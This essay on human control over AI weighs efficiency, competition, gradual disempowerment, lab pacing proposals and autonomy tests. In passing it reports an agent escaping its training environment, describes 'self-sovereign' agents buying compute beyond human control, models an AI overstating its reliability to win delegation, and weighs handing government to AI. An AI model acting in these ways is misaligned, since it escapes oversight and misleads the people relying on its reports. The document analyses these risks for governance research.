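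Adding more AI does not clearly relieve reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on interviews and a survey with 2,590 responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up. They found it more useful to have time set aside for review, catch problems before review began, and focus on the most important concerns. AI was also shifting reviewers' attention towards design and intent. This could preserve much of their authority, since asking what a change is for is closer to setting its aim than checking minor details is.

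*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that people approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups, and monitor the rest. Approving every decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results takes far less time but reveals harm to individuals late. An organisation that followed the recommendation would review fewer decisions but could give each of them enough time.

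### How better advice could leave people worse off

The costs so far are immediate. Acemoglu and colleagues give the most fully worked-out reason to think that avoiding them could be more expensive in the long run. Their model of knowledge collapse has four main assumptions:

- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one will need the money. The second is worth nothing without the first.
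- The effort of learning produces both kinds. But each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her, so she makes the effort only for the sake of her own decision.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI advice concerns the person's own situation and adds nothing to general knowledge.

Better advice from AI gives people less reason to learn. Each person loses little by learning less, but together they add less to the general knowledge that everyone's decisions rely on. As that knowledge shrinks, knowing one's own situation also becomes less useful, so people have even less reason to learn.

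With some constants set to 1, two equations describe the process:

e^(α − 1) = G(X) × g(k + e + τ)

1/X′ = 1/(X + Ne) + d

In the first equation, e is the effort a person chooses, X is the stock of general knowledge and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The left side is the burden of a little more effort, which rises faster the larger α is. The right side is the value of that effort to her. G(X) is the chance that her general knowledge is good enough, k is what she knows about her situation without trying, and g is the benefit of knowing it a little better, which shrinks the more she already knows. The second equation gives the next generation's stock of general knowledge, X′. N measures how widely people pool what they learn, and d measures how fast that knowledge goes out of date.

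The table shows where the model settles for one set of invented values (α = 2, k = 0.5, N = 20 and d = 0.25).

| Accuracy of AI advice (τ) | Learning effort (no AI = 100) | Right about general matters | Right about own situation | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 62% | 56% |
| 1.2 | 36 | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| 2.3 | 16 | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| 3.6 | 6 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| 5.8 | 1 | 52% | 99% | 51% |

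AI advice helps a great deal at first. But once people are right about their own situation nine times in ten, better advice adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. In the last row, people with nearly perfect advice make slightly worse decisions than people with no AI, and they are slightly worse off even after counting the effort they save.

In this example, a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by 1%. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. At an elasticity of four, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Above four, a society that starts with little general knowledge ends up with none, while one that starts with more can remain stable. Beyond a certain accuracy of advice, however, every such society ends up with none. Below four, this collapse does not happen, but welfare still declines once the advice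 is accurate enough.

Each generation in the model benefits from taking AI advice, so taking it is no mistake, but later generations bear the loss. A person who insists on working things out for herself bears the whole burden and gets almost none of the benefit, so personal resolve is a weak remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who withholds AI advice until general knowledge has recovered and then permanently limits its accuracy by adding noise. They also find that pooling knowledge more widely always raises welfare. Another option would be to pay people for what they add to shared knowledge, which would not require making anyone's advice worse.

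In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider limits on accuracy politically infeasible and prefer better pooling. They point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which their result depends. It may well differ between fields, since doctors have to study no matter what advice they can get. The model also leaves out the possibility that people spend the effort they save on harder problems that add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi think the central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically.

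The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers were sharing less on this one website, but they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them.

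The model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In formal mathematics, for example, AI systems already produce new results, and computers can check the proofs. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI discoveries to the model, general knowledge never disappears, but more accurate advice still reduces it. They get this result by holding the flow of AI discoveries fixed while the advice improves. If the same progress improved both, general knowledge could grow even as people learned less. The efficiency case for human effort would then be much weaker, and people would depend on AI for general knowledge as well as advice.

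### Many deciders and one system

Koralus makes a related but less mathematical argument, drawing on Friedrich Hayek's account of markets. In that account, when tin becomes scarce, buyers and sellers who each know a little move the price, and no planner has to know the cause. Koralus values both markets and science mainly because they can correct themselves. A central AI system has a built-in picture of the world, and the more people rely on that picture to understand their options, the fewer chances they have to discover where it is wrong.

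Suppose 100 hospitals must choose between two treatments for a new disease. A shared AI system has a 95% chance of picking the better one, and each hospital deciding separately has an 80% chance. If they decide separately, about 20 choose badly, but after a year they see the other 80 getting better results and switch, for a total of 20 hospital-years of worse treatment. If they all follow the shared system, there is a 5% chance that all 100 choose badly, which averages five hospital-years of worse treatment for each year the mistake lasts. The shared system is therefore better only if someone would notice its mistake within four years.

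If a shared system chose the worse treatment for every hospital, the mistake could take a long time to notice, because no hospital would be using the other treatment. The system could fix this without human deciders by assigning the other treatment to some hospitals at random, as in a clinical trial, and could learn the answer faster than 100 separate committees would. The committees also wouldn't help much if they all consulted the same model. Hayek's argument supports variety and honest comparison, and human control is one way to get them.

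*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models systems that pool people's beliefs and supports the same conclusion. In the model, local systems trained on nearby or specialised data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. This is a reason to want many AI systems, whoever makes the final decisions.

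Koralus adds that when one system sets the criteria for everybody, gaming them becomes worthwhile, a risk that a clinical trial would not remove. Companies already sell services that help their clients appear in ChatGPT's answers. Similar models trained on the same data are open to the same tactics. People who decide separately can also be persuaded, but a seller has to persuade them one at a time.

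### Paying to decide for oneself

All of these arguments treat human control as a means to better results, but people may also want it for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to measure how much. Participants could keep a decision or delegate it to another person whose interests partly differed from theirs. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make before she would delegate. Her answer identified two gambles that she treated as equally good, one in which she kept control and one in which she delegated. She later valued the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Most participants valued the delegation gamble more highly, which means they had required better prospects before giving up control. The difference between the two values measures how much they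 valued control itself.

The participants were delegating to a person, in a laboratory, with modest sums at stake. They might be less reluctant to hand a decision to a machine, because it isn't a rival, or more reluctant, because it can't be blamed.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey published in November, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about a set of 45 tasks. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication to AI than physical health, mental health or professional work. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, and people who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In their own words, many said they would let AI do much of a task if they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say.

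These are statements about imagined cases, and people often say they want control that they don't use. Researchers would learn more by offering each user a choice between a cheaper service that decides for her and a more expensive one that asks her first, and varying the price difference.

An AI system that advises people on whether to delegate may leave out the value they place on keeping control. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a user and an AI that both care how well a task turns out, but the AI ignores the user's loss of control. Suppose a woman would accept results three points worse to plan her own holiday, and the AI would plan it two points better. The AI favours delegation, but she would rather plan it herself. If she has to rely on the AI's report of its reliability, it has a reason to exaggerate. A system trained only on the quality of results could have this bias without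 anyone intending it.

Wanting control justifies only the losses a person bears themselves, so it gives a benefits officer no reason to overrule a machine that makes better decisions, since claimants would bear the losses.

### Which conflicts last

The conflict between control and efficiency therefore varies by case. Human control sometimes improves results immediately, and sometimes worsens them at first but improves them over time. In other cases it worsens them permanently, and the only question is whether control is worth the loss.

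| Case | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | People identifying birds with an AI less accurate than they are | The combination beats the AI alone, because people correct more answers than they spoil |
| Conflict now but not later | An insurance assessor who decides some claims herself so that she can take over if the machine fails | The errors her practice prevents in bad years outnumber those it adds in ordinary ones |
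| Lasting conflict | People overruling a more accurate detector of fake hotel reviews | The combination still trails the AI after training and feedback, and nothing learned from the work repays the loss |

A case can move from one row to another. The AI in the bird experiment was right 73% of the time, and the same people could hinder a much more accurate one. As machines improve, more cases will probably become lasting conflicts, unless the human contributes something the machine can't get. For example, a patient who tells her doctor that she would give up three months of life to stay at home defines what a good decision is for her. A more accurate machine would still need her answer, although it could ask her the question itself.

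Some lasting conflicts between human control and efficiency matter more than others. Hardly anyone would accept worse results to sort hotel reviews by hand, but many people would accept slightly worse odds to choose their own medical treatment. The treatment case is also a lasting conflict if the machine's choice would always have given them longer to live, though choosing for themselves reduces efficiency only if efficiency is measured by length of life.

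To find out whether reviewers help today, an organisation could have them record their own answer before they see the machine's, then check both against the truth in a random sample of cases. The sample should include cases where the two agreed, because both may have made the same error. Suppose reviewers override 3% of the machine's answers in yes-or-no cases, and two-thirds of those overrides are right. The organisation would need about 70 overrides, or some 2,300 cases, for a good chance of showing that overrides fix more errors than they introduce. It can't run this test if the truth never comes out or people disagree about what it is.

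Later benefits are harder to measure. An insurer would have to know how often its machine fails, how long the insurer takes to notice, and how fast unpractised staff lose their skill, which the experiments on individual skill have only begun to establish. The knowledge-collapse model depends most on how sharply people cut their effort as advice improves. Researchers could estimate this by giving similar groups advice of different accuracy and recording how much they study, what they share with others and what they do with the time they save. Kallel and El Louadi think field data could also show how fast general knowledge goes out of date, but they expect that how much each person's effort adds to that knowledge will be much harder to measure.

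Code review could belong in any of the three rows. The company that He and colleagues studied could find out which by randomly assigning AI-written changes to either thorough human review or automated review, then following both groups for two years. Besides reversals, it would have to count security incidents and the hours programmers later spent repairing the code or trying to understand it. But a rival that skipped the human reviews would release software sooner, so the company might not be able to wait two years for the answer.

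## Human control under competition

Armies, governments and newspapers, like software companies, can fall behind rivals that skip human review. Those that delegate more to AI would keep displacing those that delegate less, so humanity could lose control of its affairs without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Two firms and a shared rule

Suppose two software firms sell to the same customers, and each makes a profit of €10 million a year when both review their code. A firm that stops reviewing saves €1 million in wages but loses €4 million to failures and repairs. If only one firm stops, its faster releases also take €6 million of profit from the other. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of euros.

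| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns €3 million more by dropping review, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and each earn €7 million, down from the €10 million each earned before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wiser managers would not solve the problem, because neither firm has miscalculated.

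If the firms only promise to keep reviewing, the profits in the table stay the same. A shared rule with a penalty changes them, and it removes the gain from cheating if the expected fine is more than €3 million. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed €12 million. Suppose faster AI then raises the profit a firm can take from a slower rival from €6 million to €9 million. Cheating now raises a firm's profit by €6 million, so at the same detection rate the fine has to exceed €24 million, but the cheating firm earns only €16 million that year. A fine that a firm cannot pay may not deter it, so inspectors would have to catch more violations.

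The firms could also deter each other from dropping review. If A drops review and B does the same a year later, A gains €3 million in the first year and loses €3 million every year after. This gives A a good reason to keep review if it expects to compete for a long time. The deterrent is weaker with fifty rivals, or if a year's lead is enough to win the market for good.

Other numbers would remove the dilemma. If failures cost a careless firm €8 million, it would keep reviewing even without a rule, so making firms liable for the harm they cause can sometimes replace inspection. If failures cost less than €1 million, both firms would earn more without review, and the rule would protect only what people value in human review apart from profit. The example also leaves out the customers, who might want the faster software. Competitors who agree to go slowly may be forming a cartel as well as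 protecting the public.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of pressure could lead humanity to lose its influence over society as a whole. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they cannot neglect people's needs for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaced human labour and judgment would weaken both the deliberate steering and the dependence, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

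In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers and baristas want wages, and because she is paid for her own work. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer get their income from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. The AI-funded state would also need fewer soldiers and officials, whose ability to refuse orders is a check on government. Runciman too expects AI to weaken this check.

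Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of the content in circulation, an ideology could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not correct a failing economy, or the reverse, because influence between the two can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy for one can also move the problem to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

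"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may become richer while their influence shrinks. They still vote, but the politicians they elect ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

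### Objections to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI development needs chip factories, reliable electricity and investors who expect to find customers. If the loss of human influence damaged any of these, progress might stall before the loss became permanent. This objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, because the economy could boom throughout the latter.

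Another objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex work, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. This is a forecast, and the argument is much weaker if large areas of work remain where people do better than AI or where customers insist on a human.

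People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. The paper cites Beren Millidge's objection that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

The claim that states look after people mainly because they need them is also doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners have votes and working children, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These cases suggest that laws and habits can outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them, but they don't show for how long. They also suggest that countries would do better to strengthen their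 institutions before AI replaces much human work than afterwards.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They favour mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenues, but mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more by evading a limit when it sacrifices more value. The fine needed in the two-firm example rises for the same reason. A country that gave up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might also become weaker than countries that did not.

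### Systems that do what users ask

Companies could try to prevent this by building AI systems that carry out their users' intentions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is not enough. By "agency" they mean people's control over their present and future goals, which includes much of what autonomy covers. The usual approach is to take a person's intentions as given and check whether the system follows them. But the system also influences those intentions, as in McCord's "constitutional drift". A system built to satisfy someone's wishes can therefore succeed by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

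Suppose a woman likes swimming, chess and painting equally. By chance, her AI assistant suggests swimming twice in the first week. She enjoys it, so the assistant suggests it more often, and she gets better at it and enjoys it more. A year later she wants only to swim, and the assistant is giving her what she wants. It has never lied to her or pressured her.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated truthful, non-coercive systems that recommended actions to simple learning agents. Small random biases could grow until the agents had fewer real options. A system that could affect the agents' values could change them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that this mechanism is possible but do not measure how strongly it affects real people, who also become absorbed in hobbies without AI.

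Competition could make the problem worse. In the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that competes for high ratings has a commercial reason to build a system that produces more such conversations.

Mitelut and colleagues would make preserving agency a separate goal, with its own penalty, instead of assuming that users' intentions already include it. They also suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. A company that adopted these measures might please its users less, so it would face the same dilemma as a firm that kept human review. Mitelut and colleagues add that AI systems would increasingly have to evaluate effects on agency, because people could not predict how superhuman systems would change their future choices. People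 would then depend on AI to assess how much control they had kept.

### The Altman and Brockman proposal

Leaders of AI companies now say publicly that competition is pushing them to move too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

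On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit on superintelligence in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

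Under the proposal, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Testers calculate it from the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A perplexity of eight means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores are better.

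Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and offering to work on shared measures. But he objects to basing a limit on perplexity, because it is measured after the first stage of training and misses what a model learns in the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems. He argues that such a limit would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and that they could easily game the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who is unsure that perplexity suits pacing but prefers it to computing power alone, because labs keep learning to do more with the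 same amount of computing power.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the essay, is harsher and calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, since a lab that followed the second principle would sometimes have to stop. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essay does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In the two-firm example, a rule without inspections or fines leaves each firm's incentives unchanged.

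In an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance and that even this might fail. Limits that loosen over time restrict labs less than a complete stop would, but someone would still have to detect a lab that secretly exceeded them.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to do more of the enforcing. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation with five elements:

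- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a lab with access similar to that of its staff
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors
- pacing of the most advanced AI

Under the plan, a government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

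This plan would supply the inspectors that the OpenAI proposal lacks, though only in countries that passed such a law. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In the two-firm example, a third firm outside the inspectors' jurisdiction could drop review and take business from the other two, which would then press their government to relax the rule.

Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution, because recruits and customers prefer responsible companies. If customers paid each firm in the example an extra €4 million for reviewed software, both would keep reviewing without any rule. Amodei says Anthropic has attracted many recruits this way and that rivals have copied some of its practices, but his call for legislation suggests that he does not expect this to be enough. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture,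 or seeking rules that benefit itself. In the two-firm example, both firms earn more under the rule, which gives the accusation some basis, but the example also shows that a rule can be worth having even if it benefits the firms.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want AI legislation. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the president and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and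 police yourselves."

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. One of its four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The announcement does not propose penalties.

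### The case for handing over authority

These proposals all assume that humans should stay in charge, but some writers disagree. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a more cautious alternative, an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and only where those wishes largely agree. Even Mitelut and colleagues concede in a footnote that safe AI systems might promote human well-being better if they chose people's goals for them than if they pursued goals people chose themselves.

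The moral argument is a larger version of the donor's case, in which more children went untreated because she insisted on her own choice. Human governments have fought wars, permitted slavery and let people starve. If machines would govern more wisely and justly, people who insist on human rule are asking others to suffer for it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

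A careful defender would presumably require the machines to first have a long record of better decisions on matters where people can judge the results. The machines would also have to take their aims from the people they govern, not from the company that built them. The transfer would have to happen in stages, with general consent.

Even if the machines are probably wise, it matters whether people can reverse the decision to let them govern. Suppose human government is worth 100 points a year for the next hundred years, government by wise machines is worth 150, and government by bad ones is worth nothing. Suppose also that people are 90% sure the machines are wise.

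| Policy | Expected points over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Keep human government | 10,000 |
| Hand over now, permanently | 13,500 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then hand over permanently | 13,150 |
| Test for ten years, then hand over only if a perfect test shows the machines are wise | 14,050 |
| Hand over now, and take authority back after ten years if the machines are bad | 14,400 |

On these numbers, a permanent handover is better than keeping human government, so the proposal deserves a serious answer. But testing first is better still if the test would catch at least about 40% of bad machines and never reject wise ones. The reversible handover scores highest only on the assumption that people could take authority back from machines that had run the army and the economy for ten years. Otherwise it would be worth no more than the permanent handover. A bad machine government could also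 be much worse than nothing, which would strengthen the case for testing.

Competition would make people less patient. A country that planned to test AI for ten years might shorten the test only because it feared a rival that handed its army over to AI at once.

It is also unclear who could consent, since no one can do so on behalf of all humanity. If 70% of the world's adults voted for a permanent handover to AI, the other 30% could not move anywhere it didn't apply, and people not yet born would have had no vote. Future generations never choose the institutions they inherit, but they can usually change them, and a permanent handover would take that power away. Kant's view that nobody may renounce enlightenment on behalf of later generations seems to apply here. A handover that people had to renew by vote every ten years would avoid much of this objection. But people would then still hold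 final authority, as long as they could judge the AI systems well enough to vote sensibly and the systems obeyed the result.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would meet none of these conditions. Humanity could end up under machine government without a test or a vote, and without anyone ever deciding on it.

### Signs that control is slipping or holding

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for AI companies: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how companies divide their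 computing power.

The first of these matters because AI could eventually build its successors alone. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes Burnham's reading of a letter from the UK AI Security Institute to members of Parliament. The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. It said it was highly uncertain whether AI could do the work without any human involvement.

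However, a high share does not prove that people have lost control. Directors of a company where AI makes 90% of the decisions may still be able to reverse any of them. How to tell useful help from harmful displacement is an unsolved research question, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Better evidence would come from watching what happens when people use their authority at high expense.

One possibility in the table comes from an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as reported by Axios. Ball describes "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control.

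| Where to look | Control is slipping | Control is holding |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | Firms that keep useful human review lose business until they drop it | These firms survive, or a rule makes their rivals review too |
| AI labs | A lab passes an agreed limit and suffers no consequence | Outside evaluators discover the breach and the lab has to stop |
| Governments | AI provides most of the revenue, and voters can no longer change policy | Revenue shifts in the same way, but voters still change policy |
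| Public services | Officials want to switch a system off but cannot manage without it | They switch it off for a week as a drill, and staff do the work |
| Independent agents | Agents pay for their own computing power, and nobody can stop them | An identifiable person or organisation can shut each one down |

In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This shows that a leading lab can stop for a while right after a serious incident. Better evidence of lasting control would be a similar pause by a lab that was behind its rivals, or a regulator that could make all the labs stop together.

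## Tests for when delegation is acceptable

Even a law that slowed every AI lab would leave people to decide what to hand over to the systems they already have. Philosophers, computer scientists and at least one AI company have proposed tests for this, and four cases show where the tests conflict:

- A driver follows a navigation app on every trip.
- A saver asks an AI adviser to choose her pension fund and takes the one it ranks highest.
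- A citizen describes his priorities to an AI assistant and votes for the candidate it recommends.
- A judge reads a program's summary of a case and imposes the sentence it recommends.

In each case the machine draws the conclusion and a person acts on it. We assume all four machines perform their tasks well, since any sensible test would reject one that didn't.

### What people would approve of

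Under the most familiar test, delegation is acceptable if a person would approve of relying on the machine if she thought about it. The test comes from theories by Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and others about what makes a desire someone's own. Harry Frankfurt's version, which requires a person to identify with what she wants, seemed to make the Deferential Wife autonomous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes problems with two readings of "identifies". If it means admitting that a desire is one's own, even an addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, because people are responsible for many traits they dislike. Dworkin changed his view partly in response. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, by 1988 he no longer required identification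 itself, but he did require, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

In a 1991 paper, Christman added a condition about how desires form. He proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be unimpeded, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose the saver has come to like risky funds because her adviser kept ranking them first. If she would have objected had she noticed the rankings shaping her taste, the taste isn't fully her own, even if she is happy with it now.

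Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, turns this idea into a rule about reliance. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, as trust in a good encyclopedia does. A saver who would keep trusting her adviser regardless of its record fails this condition, even if she approves of her own loyalty.

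Claude has to apply the rule itself, often by guessing what a user would endorse. A request for code looks much the same from a student as from a manager in a hurry. Asking people directly would help, but they may answer quickly without reflecting. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a five-minute survey that collected nearly 1,000 responses about 100 tasks. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of them. Cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most. AI was far weaker then, and willingness to delegate rose with trust in the machine, so the same people might answer differently today. They would probably still disagree with one another, though. If people want different things from life, the same delegation can pass the test for one person and fail it for another, which makes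 the test hard to turn into a law.

Koralus makes the idea of reflection more precise with the concept of "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by her own standards, whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat whatever looks good, because she would probably choose the same thing if she stopped to ask about her health or whether to go shopping instead. If the fridge holds mostly cake and champagne, she would probably change her first choice if she considered the questions that she herself thinks she should ask about her diet.

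She doesn't have to ask these questions every time, because then she could never decide anything. She only has to respond to them when they come up, and she may ignore some altogether. A guest enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to wonder whether there is a better dinner somewhere else, and a scientist doesn't need to first refute the idea that a demon is faking her data.

It also doesn't matter who raises the question. If an adviser asks the saver whether she minds owning shares in arms manufacturers, she may change her mind, but the new view is still hers. A prompt can also move someone to a choice he would drop if he thought about it, even without taking away any options. In another of Koralus's examples, a hurried customer of a food delivery app would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A sign about today's most popular dishes makes him worry about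 missing out, so he orders one of those instead.

It is hard to decide which questions count. Koralus concedes that nobody can settle this completely, because an inquiry into the right questions would need limits too, and those would also have to be settled. He leaves the matter to communities of people seeking the truth, who often agree on what to ask even when they disagree on the answers. This is plausible for pensions, where most advisers would ask about risk, fees and retirement age, but less plausible for elections, where the parties disagree about which questions matter.

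### What people must still be able to do

A person can approve of relying on a machine and still be unable to do anything if it goes wrong. Several tests therefore depend on what people can still do while they delegate. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, summarises a classification of language model uses by how much judgment people delegate and how much "epistemic control" they keep, roughly their own grasp of the knowledge behind the answer.

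A teacher grading essays illustrates both. If she has read an essay and asks a model to check the spelling, she delegates little judgment and keeps control. If she has read it and asks for a grade, she delegates a great deal of judgment but could still spot an absurd result. If she grades it herself using only the model's summary, she keeps the judgment but loses control of the evidence. If she asks for a grade without reading the essay, she gives up both judgment and control.

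These uses can look alike on a screen. Mühlhoff examines automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration, and finds that interfaces and institutional framing can hide how much judgment people have delegated. He treats prompts as "delegation artifacts" because they show how a user and a system have divided the work. An outsider can therefore see some deference in a prompt, but can't tell from it whether the teacher read the essay.

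Mühlhoff argues that AI use is defensible only if it remains "tool use", in which the user controls the underlying knowledge, judges independently, and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication. The user may still get the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which human experts have no meaningful control over the result and are there only to absorb liability.

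Yao's conditions apply to whole institutions, and they would still matter if the machine were flawless. A city could use such a machine to speed up traffic, protect pedestrians or reduce emissions, but it would still have to choose among those goals. The conditions closely follow the five capacities that Yao wants people to keep. People must still be able to shape the goals, connect the results to reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, take part in the practices that matter, and switch to an alternative if dependence becomes dangerous.

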